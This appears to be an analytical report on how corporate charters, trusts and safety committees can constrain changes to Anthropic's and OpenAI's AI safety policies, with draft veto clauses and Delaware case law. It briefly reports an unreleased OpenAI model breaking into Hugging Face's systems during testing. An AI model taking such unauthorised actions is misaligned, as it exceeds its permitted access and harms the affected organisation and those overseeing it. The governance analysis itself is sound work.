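The charter defines what the Class T share can do, and the trust's own founding document, the trust agreement, governs the trustees who use it. Anthropic kept the agreement private in the years before the listing. The charter alone doesn't show how many trustees must agree to remove a director, who can dismiss a trustee, or whether the trustees may spend money on lawyers and technical advice.

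The most important unknown is who can amend the agreement. If a group of stockholders can, it could weaken the trust without amending the charter. The class vote would not protect against this, because the Class T share would keep all its rights while the trustees lost their freedom to use them.

In a partial account from 2023, Anthropic's outside lawyers wrote that the trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic combines its pursuit of profit with its mission. The company can enforce the trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have owned a large enough stake for long enough. Investors who thought the trust had neglected profit could therefore sue a trustee who removed directors to protect a safety test. The lawyers do not list members of the public, whom the mission is meant to benefit, among those who can sue.

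### Who approves changes to Anthropic's safety policy

Under Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who oversees the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The board can approve a change even if the trustees object.

This right to be consulted is weaker than the trust's right to notice. The right to notice belongs to the Class T stock, but the right to be consulted is in the policy, which the board can rewrite. The board could therefore remove the consultation requirement after consulting the trustees about the change. Rolls-Royce's articles avoid this problem by making the list of protected rules one of the protected rules.

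Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to *The Filing*, a blog post on thesythesis.ai, the trust can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. That would help the trustees find out whether Anthropic is following its rules and could give them a reason to replace a director, but it is still only a right to information. The S-1 mentions no Class T vote on the policy and describes the stock as having no votes on general matters beyond its power over the Class T directors.

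The board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members include Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard. A board committee can examine a policy change closely, but a majority of the board can normally change the committee's members or mandate. The trust influences the committee only by electing directors.

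On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems, taking as long as is necessary". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* also quotes him as saying the company would not bend to business or political pressure. The promise may be sincere and would be embarrassing to break, but it gives no stockholder or trustee the power to stop a release, and a later chief executive could take a different view.

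### The OpenAI Foundation's power over directors

OpenAI completed its conversion to a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit that had controlled it became the OpenAI Foundation, which received about 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation also holds Class N shares, which let it appoint the members of the company's board and replace them at any time. (The letter is a coincidence. Anthropic's Class N is the stock without votes that it gives to business partners.)

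On paper, the OpenAI Foundation has more power than Anthropic's trust because it can replace the whole board, not just four of seven directors. If the board weakened a safety policy, the Foundation could appoint new directors whose priorities were closer to its own. As at Anthropic, the weaker policy would stand until the new directors reversed it.

The Foundation is less independent than the LTBT. When the restructuring closed, almost all of the Foundation's directors were also directors of the company. If they loosened the safety policy as company directors, they would have to act as Foundation directors to remove themselves from the company's board. The directors who held Akzo Nobel's priority shares had the same conflict. The Foundation also has a large financial stake in OpenAI's success, whereas the LTBT has none in Anthropic's.

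In Fortune's account of the debate over mission guardians, Fried argues that OpenAI's restructuring didn't solve the underlying problem. A nonprofit with full control over directors can still use that control badly or not at all. The Foundation's defenders can reply that OpenAI's safety commitments also rest on conditions that two state attorneys general negotiated.

### A committee that can halt a release

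The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities, so OpenAI needed them not to oppose the restructuring. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection in October 2025, and California's, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding with the company. OpenAI's main commitments on control and safety were as follows:

| Subject | Commitment |
|---|---|
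| Directors' priorities | On safety and security issues, the company's directors consider only the mission and not stockholders' financial interests |
| Releases | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, up to halting the release of a model |
| The committee's chair | Sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's board, which the chair may observe |
| Separation of the boards | Within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including the chair, do not serve on the company's board |
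| Changes in governance | OpenAI gives the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes |

The committee's power over releases is the closest thing at either company to a safety veto. The committee can use it even if a model meets the standards in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so if OpenAI loosened the framework, the committee could still apply the old standards to each release. A veto over changes to a policy's text would give less protection, because a company could keep the text and interpret it loosely.

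Unlike a class veto, however, this power does not require OpenAI to get consent before it acts. OpenAI can release a model unless the committee steps in, much as the Belgian gas companies could act unless the minister objected. The committee therefore has to know about the release and object in time. Its power also concerns releases, so it may not stop OpenAI from training a model or using one internally under a weaker policy.

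A class veto is also harder to take away than a committee's power. If a charter gives a class of stock a veto, the company needs that class's vote to amend that provision. A committee has no such protection from the board that appoints it. The Foundation's board could ordinarily replace the members of the Safety and Security Committee with people more willing to approve a release, without a stockholder vote.

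OpenAI's promises to the attorneys general make up for part of this weakness. If OpenAI abolished the committee or took away its power to halt releases, either state could sue it for breaking its commitments. It is less clear what the states could do if the Foundation kept the committee but filled it with people who oppose caution. The notice requirement gives the states time to object to a change in governance but does not require their consent. The attorneys general are also politicians, and their successors may have other priorities.

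The parties can also change commitments of this kind by agreement. Fortune suggested that OpenAI might ask to modify its agreement with the attorneys general. The company and a state official could then relax the conditions without the consent of the public, on whose behalf the official had negotiated. A class veto held by an independent trust would at least require another party to agree.

### Who approves changes to the Preparedness Framework

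OpenAI's managers have more authority over its safety policy than Anthropic's managers have over theirs. Under the April 2025 edition of the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of internal safety leaders, reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's chief executive or a designee then decides. The Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

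By default, OpenAI can change its framework without a board vote, while Anthropic's 2024 rules required one. As the holder of Class N, the Foundation has no consent right over the text, and the framework doesn't mention one. The Safety and Security Committee can intervene, but a change takes effect if the committee does nothing. Under Anthropic's procedure, directors have to vote for a change, so the trust knows afterwards which of them to hold responsible.

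### OpenAI's unpublished prospectus

OpenAI has not yet had to disclose its share terms to public investors. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes OpenAI's statement of 8 June 2026 that it had recently submitted a confidential S-1 and that a listing might "be a while". American rules let a company keep its draft prospectus private at first, but it must make the prospectus public at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares. When Anthropic listed, Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Closes Up 17% While Nasdaq Falls* reported that OpenAI expected to follow in 2027.

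OpenAI's structure could still change before it lists, as Anthropic's did over seven drafts. Anthropic's first draft had no founders' share, but that share ended up with more than half of the general vote. OpenAI could also add a founders' class or alter the Foundation's rights. The description of Class N will be the most useful part of OpenAI's prospectus for judging the Foundation's power, especially any vote that can end the class without the Foundation's consent. The prospectus will also show whether OpenAI has written the committee's power to halt releases into the charter or left it in the agreements with the two states.

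## Drafting a veto over changes to an AI safety policy

A drafter has no existing clause to copy for a veto over changes to a safety policy. But Anthropic and OpenAI have both revised their safety policies, Anthropic eight times by July 2026, and the drafter can check proposed wording against those revisions. The three clauses below are illustrations written for this report. They assume that a trust holds the single Class S share and that the charter defines "Safety Policy".

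> Any amendment: The Company shall not amend, replace or repeal the Safety Policy without the prior written consent of the Class S holder.

> The Company shall not make any change that materially weakens the Safety Policy's protection against catastrophic harm without the Class S holder's prior written consent.

> **Listed changes.** Without the prior written consent of the Class S holder, the Company shall not change the Safety Policy so as to (1) raise a capability threshold, (2) remove a required test or safeguard, or (3) remove, or add a condition to, a duty to pause training or release.

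A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. One example is being able to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon.

### How Anthropic's pause pledge changed

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, promised to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed Anthropic to pausing training of any model of equal or greater ability if a model needed the stricter safeguards known as ASL-3 and the company couldn't meet the security standard. The pause would last until it could. If temporary measures also failed, Anthropic would withdraw the model from customers or delete its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

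Even then, the pledge had a footnote that allowed Anthropic to lower the required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent protection and posed a serious risk to the world.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026, made the company's promises to delay depend on its competitors. Anthropic now promises to delay in only two situations, both involving models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If it has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them. Anthropic has no duty to delay if a competitor without strong safety measures is level with it.

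When it announced the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic also argues that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones set the pace. Trustees might have accepted these arguments, but a veto would have required Anthropic to persuade them, whereas its policy only required it to consult them.

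The rewrite also added protections by requiring Anthropic to publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months and to have outside experts review the report in some circumstances.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI issued the second edition of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Variant quotes a provision under which OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously refused to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk".

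According to The Decoder, the new edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release for a model with High capability, and also during development for one with Critical capability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the new text, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical capability. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a risk category, on the grounds that it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument unconvincing.

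In July 2026, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The next month OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the finished text, so the clauses can be tested only against its stated aims.

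### Testing the clauses

| Revision | Any amendment | Material weakening | Listed changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025: may adjust safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without them | Consent needed | Probably needed | Arguable |
| OpenAI, April 2025: may release models above "medium risk" if they have safeguards | Consent needed | Arguable | Arguable |
| OpenAI, April 2025: stops tracking persuasion | Consent needed | Arguable | Probably needed, because tests go too |
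| Anthropic, May 2025: excludes more insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must stop | Consent needed | Arguable | Probably not needed |
| Anthropic, February 2026: makes its duty to pause depend on competitors | Consent needed | Almost certainly needed | Consent needed |
| Anthropic, February 2026: no longer names radiological and nuclear weapons in its thresholds | Consent needed | Arguable | Probably needed, because tests go too |
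| Anthropic, February 2026: adds Risk Reports and outside review | Consent needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Anthropic, April 2026: lets the LTBT approve the outside reviewers | Consent needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Anthropic, May 2026: redefines the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | Consent needed | Arguable | Arguable |
| Anthropic, July 2026: shows unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees instead of all cleared staff | Consent needed | Probably not needed | Probably not needed |

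The any-amendment clause covers everything in the table, but it also covers every improvement. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, so it would have needed five consents in 134 days. One of the changes gave the trust itself more power. The trustees would presumably have agreed to that one quickly, though they could have withheld consent to get something else.

The same clause would have let a holder delay OpenAI's rewrite after the breach. But OpenAI applied stricter controls without waiting for the new text. Amelia Glaese, a research and safety executive, said staff couldn't proceed with affected work until it met the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. A company can usually be more careful than its policy requires without amending the policy.

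The material-weakening clause allows improvements but leaves much room for dispute over whether a change weakens the policy. For example, the May 2026 change to a threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* made it harder to cross in one respect and easier in another. Under version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" a capable team make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Under version 3.4 (2026), the model must be able to replace a scarce expert, which is harder, but the weapon need only be about as destructive as COVID-19.

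The parties could also disagree about which changes are material. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) called the insider exclusion a "minor revision". The security standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the revision extended the exclusion to all state-compromised insiders and other sophisticated ones. Anthropic made the change in the same month it first put ASL-3 safeguards into use. It said that stolen weights mattered less to the threats in question than misuse by large numbers of users. That could be right, but a trustee might still want to ask why the company narrowed the standard just as it had to meet it.

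The listed-changes clause clearly covers the pause pledge, because Anthropic added conditions to it. It less clearly covers the OpenAI sentence about rivals, which leaves every threshold, test and safeguard in place and only allows OpenAI to relax them later. Adding "or create an exception" to the list would cover that sentence, and adding "or narrow" would cover the change about insiders. But both additions respond to ways companies have already loosened their policies, and the next company may find another way.

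### Fixing the baseline

A veto over changes needs a fixed text to compare them with. If the charter defines the Safety Policy as "the policy in force from time to time", a board could argue that a replacement is simply the policy now in force. The definition should name a version and date, and the company should deposit a copy with the charter and give another to the holder.

Section 102(d) of the DGCL allows most charter provisions to depend on facts outside the charter, if the charter clearly states how those facts affect the provisions. So the charter can refer to the deposited text "as changed with the consent of the Class S holder", and each approved version becomes the new baseline.

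Some important rules may be confidential. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy mentions a list of specific weapons-related capabilities that would lead the company to strengthen its safeguards, and the company treats the list as sensitive. A company could shorten such a list without changing the published policy. The charter could protect the list by recording its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that would change if anyone altered the list. The trustees could then check that their private copy is the original.

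The definition also has to name every document that matters. OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework for its legal obligations alongside its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It also has a Model Spec on how its models should behave. NDTV's *OpenAI Rewrites Rulebook, 5 Core Values, Human Intent To Lead New Models* reports that OpenAI revised the Model Spec after the breach. Anthropic's version 3.0 leaves many planned safeguards to a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals the company says are not hard commitments. A veto limited to the main policy wouldn't stop Anthropic from dropping one of those goals. The clause should therefore treat moving a rule into an unprotected document as removing it.

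Gaps in the baseline policy are easy to overlook. Anthropic's early policies left the safeguards for its most capable future models largely undefined. The company wrote in 2026 that it could have defined them in a way that made compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's spirit. A less scrupulous company could fill the gap that way without removing a safeguard or raising a threshold. OpenAI faced a similar gap with its Astra model. In August 2026 it said it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that level and described the safeguards required, although OpenAI had apparently not finished rewriting its framework. A charter can require consent before the company fills a gap, and bar release of the models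 concerned until the company has filled it.

The parties must also decide whether and when voluntary improvements become part of the baseline. If they do so at once, the company can't withdraw one without consent, so it may hesitate to try measures like Anthropic's outside reviews, which Anthropic describes as an experiment. If they never do, the company can announce an improvement and quietly drop it later. A reasonable compromise is to let the company label an improvement as a trial for up to a year, after which it must either drop the improvement openly or accept it as part of the baseline.

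### Defining a weakening

If the veto covers any change that "weakens protection," the parties could dispute whether a change makes the world more dangerous, which a court would struggle to decide. Anthropic, for example, could say that the February 2026 rewrite of its safety policy made the world safer, because pausing alone might let careless competitors take the lead.

A better test is whether the change lets the company do something the baseline forbids, or skip something the baseline requires. If it does, it weakens the policy. Suppose Anthropic can't meet the security standard for a new model, and a competitor with poor safeguards is equally advanced. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to pause training of comparable models unless it first amended the policy, while version 3.0 lets it continue. The pause rule is therefore weaker, whether or not the change was wise.

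The clause should also prevent trade-offs between unrelated rules. If a board may compare the old and new policies as a whole, it can claim that a new duty, such as Anthropic's Risk Reports, makes up for a looser duty to pause. The charter can provide that each rule change is judged separately and that the holder may consent to part of a package. Anthropic could then have adopted its Risk Reports immediately and asked for consent only to loosen the duty to pause.

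Some sensible changes will fail the test. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between its regular evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter interval had forced its teams to put frequency ahead of better methods. This counts as a weakening because it let the company run evaluations less often, even though the evaluations may have improved. The trustees can approve such changes. Exempting whatever the board calls an improvement would repeat the defect in U.S. Steel's sourcing veto.

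### Routes around an amendment

A company can reach the same result as an amendment without editing anything. The charter therefore needs to cover five other routes:

- Replacement: the company withdraws the policy and issues another under a new name.
- Waiver: it exempts one model from a rule that otherwise stays in force.
- Use of an exception: OpenAI needs no amendment to relax its safeguards after a rival's release, because the framework already allows it.
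- Reinterpretation: under Anthropic's version 2.2, the chief executive or the responsible scaling officer settled the meaning of unintentionally ambiguous rules.
- Non-compliance: the company breaks the rule and leaves the text alone.

Delaware courts read special rights strictly, so the drafter should name each way the policy could be changed. Variant cites The Trade Desk, an advertising company whose charter required a two-thirds vote for some changes. In 2024 the Court of Chancery allowed the company to move its legal home to Nevada with a simple majority, because the two-thirds clause didn't mention such a move.

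Reinterpretation is the hardest to control because someone has to interpret the policy every day. The company could send the trust each written interpretation within a week, and the trust could object if it thought the interpretation allowed something the baseline forbids.

### Subsidiaries, legal duties and emergencies

The clause should say that the company "shall not, and shall not permit any entity it controls to" take the listed steps. It also has to cover model transfers, because the company could license a model to a joint venture it doesn't control. The charter can't bind the joint venture, but it can forbid the company from transferring a model unless the recipient agrees by contract to follow the policy.

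The veto should have an exception for changes required by law, which should be no wider than the legal requirement and should end when the requirement does. An official's request or a government's known preference shouldn't count as a legal requirement. Companies may rarely need the exception, since they can use separate documents for legal requirements that differ from their policy, as Anthropic already does.

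In most emergencies the company wants to do more than its policy requires. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused some work that could run code or reach the internet, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. The veto should not delay extra precautions like these. Occasionally a company may have a good reason to relax a rule quickly, for example to give security teams a model that can repair software already under attack. The charter could allow a fourteen-day waiver if the board approves it and tells the trust the same day. It should also say that a competitor's release does not count as an emergency, or the company could use the waiver every time a rival launched something.

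### Deadlines, silence and expert decisions

Trustees need enough time to understand a change, and the company needs to know when it will get an answer. The review period should start only when the trust has the old and new texts, the reasons for the change and the relevant test results. Otherwise a company could send only a draft and wait for the deadline to pass. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy lets the company publish a revision on the day it takes effect, which may leave outsiders no time to comment beforehand.

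The effect of the trustees' silence can depend on the type of change. For corrections and changes that plainly tighten the policy, the company could treat ten business days without an objection as consent, which resembles Rolls-Royce's rule for changes to definitions. For any change that might weaken the policy, silence should count as refusal. If the trustees stopped answering, the company could ask a court to order them to decide, but the court should not be able to consent on their behalf.

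An independent expert could decide technical disputes, such as whether a new threshold is higher than the old one. Rolls-Royce's articles use the company's auditors in a similar way for financial figures. Anthropic's conditions for outside reviewers would also suit this expert, who would need relevant experience, no financial interest in the company, and no close personal ties to people there. Thirty days seems enough to decide most questions, and the old rule should stay in force until the expert decides.

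The expert should decide only the technical fact and leave the charter's meaning to the court, because Section 115 of the DGCL bars a charter from keeping claims about a company's internal affairs out of Delaware's courts. The clause can also require the company to prove that a change doesn't weaken the policy. Without that requirement, a court that found the evidence evenly balanced would probably decide for the board.

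### Precision against breadth

A precisely worded veto can quickly become outdated. A drafter in 2024 might sensibly have protected "the ASL-4 standard", the safeguards planned for models beyond ASL-3. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic stopped defining future safeguards in terms of these levels, so the clause would have protected a standard that never came into use. The company also redefined its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July. In July it explained that a model would not cross the threshold if AI tools dramatically sped up research but other factors offset the gain and overall progress stayed constant. Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

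Broad wording stays useful for longer, but it produces more disputes and can cause deadlock. If the board thinks a safeguard is impossible and the trustees won't release the company from it, the company must either stop work or break the rule. It will also be tempted to reinterpret the rule until it seems achievable. Investors would dislike this uncertainty, and if the trustees kept blocking changes for unclear reasons, investors would have a good argument for removing the veto.

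The two kinds of wording work better together. The charter could refer to a list of changes that always need consent, and add a general ban on any other change that allows what the baseline forbids. The expert would decide disputes under the general ban, and the quick procedure would apply to harmless corrections. The list should be in the deposited document, so that the board and the trust can update it every year without a stockholder vote. This approach is longer and less elegant than any of the three clauses, but it avoids most of the failures shown in the table.

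### When the company doesn't follow the policy

A veto over changes to a policy's text cannot make a company apply the policy honestly. After its first year under its AI safety policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late, replaced a specified test of autonomy, and left out some basic techniques for getting a model to show its full ability. These lapses were small, and Anthropic thought they posed minimal risk. None of them involved amending the policy, so a veto over amendments would not have applied. The next version of the policy then loosened or clarified some of the rules Anthropic had found hard to follow.

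Judgement gives a company even more room. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a separate report on the model's sabotage risk partly for that reason. Another company could make the same judgement carelessly and still claim to comply with the wording of its policy.

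A veto over amendments to the policy's text would also not cover changes to staffing or budgets. The Financial Times reported in 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Even if the report were right, the veto would not have applied. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, and a company short of computing power could save some of that by monitoring less thoroughly.

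Adding non-compliance to the trigger helps, but it turns a breach of the policy into a breach of the charter. If an evaluation finished three days late counted as a breach of the charter, companies would write vaguer policies with fewer dates. The trigger should cover only knowing breaches that affect whether the company may train or release a model. The trust also has to find out about these breaches. Anthropic's current policy requires regular briefings for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the annual outside compliance review covers procedure, not whether the safety decisions were right.

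### A veto over release

The alternative is to give the trust a say over the models themselves. Variant recommends this, with a trigger that a court can check. The following version is again the author's own:

> Release: The Company shall not release any notably more capable model without the prior written consent of the Class S holder.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy has a usable definition of "notably more capable". A model qualifies if it has at least four times the effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, or six months of accumulated improvements since the last full assessment. This trigger is safer than one that depends on the company deciding that a model is dangerous. With Astra, more than three weeks passed between OpenAI saying it couldn't rule out Critical capability and concluding that the model had it. A veto that applied only after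 that conclusion would have let OpenAI choose when to ask for consent.

Under the release clause, the trust could still block the release of a particular model after several of the difficult revisions, such as Anthropic making its pause pledge conditional or OpenAI using its exception for rivals. Reinterpreting the policy wouldn't help the company either, because a court would mainly need to decide whether the model met the definition and whether the trust had consented in writing.

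But the clause would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI had not released the model involved. To cover that risk, the trust would also need a veto over training, internal use and dangerous tests. OpenAI and Anthropic make such decisions constantly, and a trust that had to approve each one would be close to managing the company. Its trustees would face great pressure to approve a profitable model once it was ready. They might start to approve everything, and the company could then cite their approval as evidence that its models were safe.

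Anthropic has adopted a limited form of this approval without using a share. Under version 3.0, the board and the LTBT must both approve a Risk Report if the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models are already dangerous. Anthropic has not recorded removing this rule in its later changelogs. The trust's veto here is stronger than its right to be consulted about policy changes, and it applies when competition is most likely to affect the company's judgement. But the company decides how much its case relies on that argument, and the board only has to consult the trust before amending the rule.

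A charter could make a similar right permanent and let outside reviewers decide when it applies. They would check each notably more capable model against the deposited policy before release and before large-scale internal use. The company would need the trust's consent to proceed only if the reviewers found a breach or couldn't tell whether the model complied. The veto over amendments would stop the company from lowering the standard the reviewers apply.

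## When a veto holder becomes a controlling stockholder

A trust that blocks the release of a profitable model could cost stockholders a lot of money, and some of them might sue. Whether they would win depends largely on whether the trust is a controlling stockholder. A controlling stockholder owes fiduciary duties to the company and the other stockholders, so it can't simply put its own interests first. An ordinary stockholder doesn't, and may use a veto for selfish reasons.

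The label also changes how a court reviews deals between the holder and the company. Courts normally apply the business judgment rule, which presumes that directors acted loyally and carefully unless the plaintiff proves otherwise. When a controlling stockholder deals with its own company, the traditional test is entire fairness. The controller must prove that the process and the price were fair, and an honest belief that they were is not enough. Controllers sometimes pass this test, but often only after a trial.

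### A selfish refusal

In *Superior Vision Services, Inc. v. ReliaStar Life Insurance Company* (Noble, 2006), the court ruled for a large investor that had used a veto for its own ends. ReliaStar owned 44% of Superior Vision and chose two of the company's five directors. The investment agreements barred dividends unless investors with two-thirds of the shares waived the ban, so ReliaStar could block a waiver.

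In 2004 ReliaStar refused a waiver and then changed its mind. The company alleged that ReliaStar did so because another large stockholder had promised to support a sale of the business. In July 2005 the whole board, including ReliaStar's two directors, approved new dividends. Every investor except ReliaStar consented. The company sued, claiming that ReliaStar was a controlling stockholder and had abused its power.

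Judge Noble of the Court of Chancery dismissed the case, although at that stage he had to assume that the company's factual claims were true. He accepted that ReliaStar had actual control over whether the company paid dividends, but it did not control the board, which had made its own decision. A stockholder who uses a right that it fairly bargained for does not, "without more", become a controller. Otherwise, every strong veto would carry an unwritten duty to look after the other stockholders. Noble left room for a different result if a holder used its rights to coerce the board.

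He also refused to require ReliaStar to have a good reason for withholding consent. The parties knew how to write such a limit, because another clause barred investors from unreasonably withholding consent to certain loans, but they left it out of the dividend clause. A charter could avoid this argument by stating that the trust may refuse consent on safety grounds alone, whatever the cost to stockholders.

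The size of ReliaStar's stake doesn't explain the result. In *Kahn v. Lynch* (1994), the Delaware Supreme Court treated Alcatel as a controller of Lynch Communication Systems, although it owned only 43% of the stock. As Noble recounts, when the independent directors disagreed with Alcatel, it reminded them of its large stake and got its way. ReliaStar owned slightly more stock but left the board free to disagree.

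### How Georgetown took over Basho

The database startup Basho Technologies had a much more aggressive investor. According to *Basho Technologies Holdco B, LLC v. Georgetown Basho Investors, LLC* (Laster, 2018), the investment firm Georgetown became the majority holder of Basho's Series F preferred stock in June 2012, which gave it a veto over any new stock ranking equal to or ahead of Series F. Basho was losing money and had few ways to borrow, so it needed to sell new stock regularly to survive. Georgetown's head, Chester Davenport, wrote that his firm was now the company's "sole life line".

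Over the next year and a half, Georgetown kept other investors away. It refused a $10 million investment from one fund and offered Basho a loan instead, then paid the instalments late to put pressure on the managers. It drove off a second fund. When a third, Southeast, offered better terms than Georgetown's own, Davenport told his team to "play along with them until time runs out". Southeast had problems of its own, because it had no committed capital and one of its main backers had doubts. By the time Southeast withdrew in January 2014, Basho's chairman did not believe the company could meet its next payroll.

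Georgetown gave the board less than twenty hours to accept its terms. It would invest $10 million, of which only $2.5 million was new money and the rest was the loan converted into stock. In return, it got a majority of the votes, four of the seven board seats, and stock that normally entitled it to twice its investment in a sale. The board agreed because it saw no alternative. Georgetown then ran Basho through a small committee, which approved loans and fees for Georgetown's affiliates. Basho ended in receivership and its stock became worthless.

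Laster found that Georgetown had controlled Basho for the purposes of that financing, although it held less than half of the votes beforehand. He relied on several kinds of pressure together. Georgetown had cut off other funding, misled the board about its intentions, undermined two chief executives, directed the company's investment bank behind management's back and threatened to sue directors personally. If it had only used its consent right, he wrote, "that fact alone would not have supported a finding of control".

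Georgetown therefore had to prove that the financing was entirely fair, but it didn't call an expert on the price. Laster ordered Georgetown and Davenport to pay $17,490,650 in damages for the financing. He ordered them and a Georgetown employee who had joined Basho's board to pay another $2,778,228 for what they did afterwards. The two awards totaled about $20.3 million before interest. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the judgment in *Davenport v. Basho Technologies Holdco B, LLC* (2019).

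A similar dispute arose at Skye Mineral Partners, a limited liability company (LLC) with a mining subsidiary. Gray Reed's *Minority Members’ Contractual Blocking Rights* explains that the business needed approval from 75% of the ownership interests to borrow or pledge assets, which gave some minority owners a veto. The National Law Review reports that these owners allegedly bankrupted the subsidiary to buy its assets cheaply. In February 2020 the Court of Chancery let the case continue. Morris James' *Chancery Allows Fiduciary Duty Claims to Proceed* describes the claim as alleging that the owners had actual control over financing decisions and used it in bad faith. Weinstein, de Wied and Jaffe (2020) note in *Skye Mineral* that the court ruled on the pleadings, so it had not found that the allegations were true.

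Morris James' *Court of Chancery Holds Veto Power May Constitute Control* calls *Williamson v. Cox* (2006) the first ruling that a veto could amount to control. The headline slightly overstates the ruling, because the court considered both the stockholders' power to veto board actions at the internet company At Home and their status as its only significant customers.

A safety trust has less reason to behave like Georgetown because it has no investment to enlarge, but it could still be treated as a controlling stockholder if it used its veto to bargain. If a trust refused to approve a release until the company was almost out of cash, and then demanded board seats and higher fees for its trustees, a court would have good grounds to compare it with Georgetown. A trust that refused and asked for nothing would be much closer to ReliaStar.

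### The 2025 definition

The older cases let a court find control from almost any combination of facts, even for a single transaction. In March 2025 Delaware's legislature replaced this approach for corporations with a fixed definition in a rewritten section 144 of the DGCL (*Senate Substitute No. 1 for Senate Bill No. 21*, Delaware General Assembly, 2025). Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) says that many people saw the law as an attempt to win back companies thinking of leaving the state. The old section dealt with interested directors and officers but, according to Goodwin's *Delaware Creates More Corporate Clarity* (2025), didn't address the fiduciary standards that applied to them.

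A person is now a controlling stockholder if at least one of these is true:

- It owns or controls a majority of the votes in general elections of directors, or in the election of directors who together hold a majority of the board's votes.
- It has the right, "by contract or otherwise", to choose a majority of the board at its own discretion.
- It has at least one-third of the votes described above, plus the power to exercise managerial authority over the company, and this makes it as powerful as a majority owner.

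Under the section, nobody else counts as a controlling stockholder. *Contract Rights and Control* (2025) supports the legislature's decision to treat contractual rights as a measure of control. But the definition covers contracts for choosing directors and doesn't mention vetoes.

A court would probably decide *Superior Vision* the same way today. ReliaStar had more than a third of the votes, but its veto over dividends gave it no authority to manage the business.

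Much of *Basho* is less secure. Before the final financing, Georgetown had no majority and only two board seats. If it had less than a third of the votes, it could not have been a controlling stockholder under the new definition, even with its threats and blocked deals. That puts the larger award against Georgetown in doubt, but not the finding that it controlled Basho after the financing, when it had a majority. Davenport would still have owed duties throughout because he was a director. The plaintiffs could also have accused Georgetown of helping him breach those duties, a claim that doesn't require control.

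The definition doesn't directly affect *Skye*, because section 144 governs corporations and Skye was an LLC. An AI developer organised as an LLC could therefore face the older, looser test.

The new section also protects many deals with controllers. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance advises companies to get approval from an informed committee of disinterested directors, disinterested stockholders, or both. Either approval is enough for most transactions, but a controller who wants to take a public company private needs both. If a deal qualifies, courts cannot award damages or issue orders against it based on a breach of fiduciary duty.

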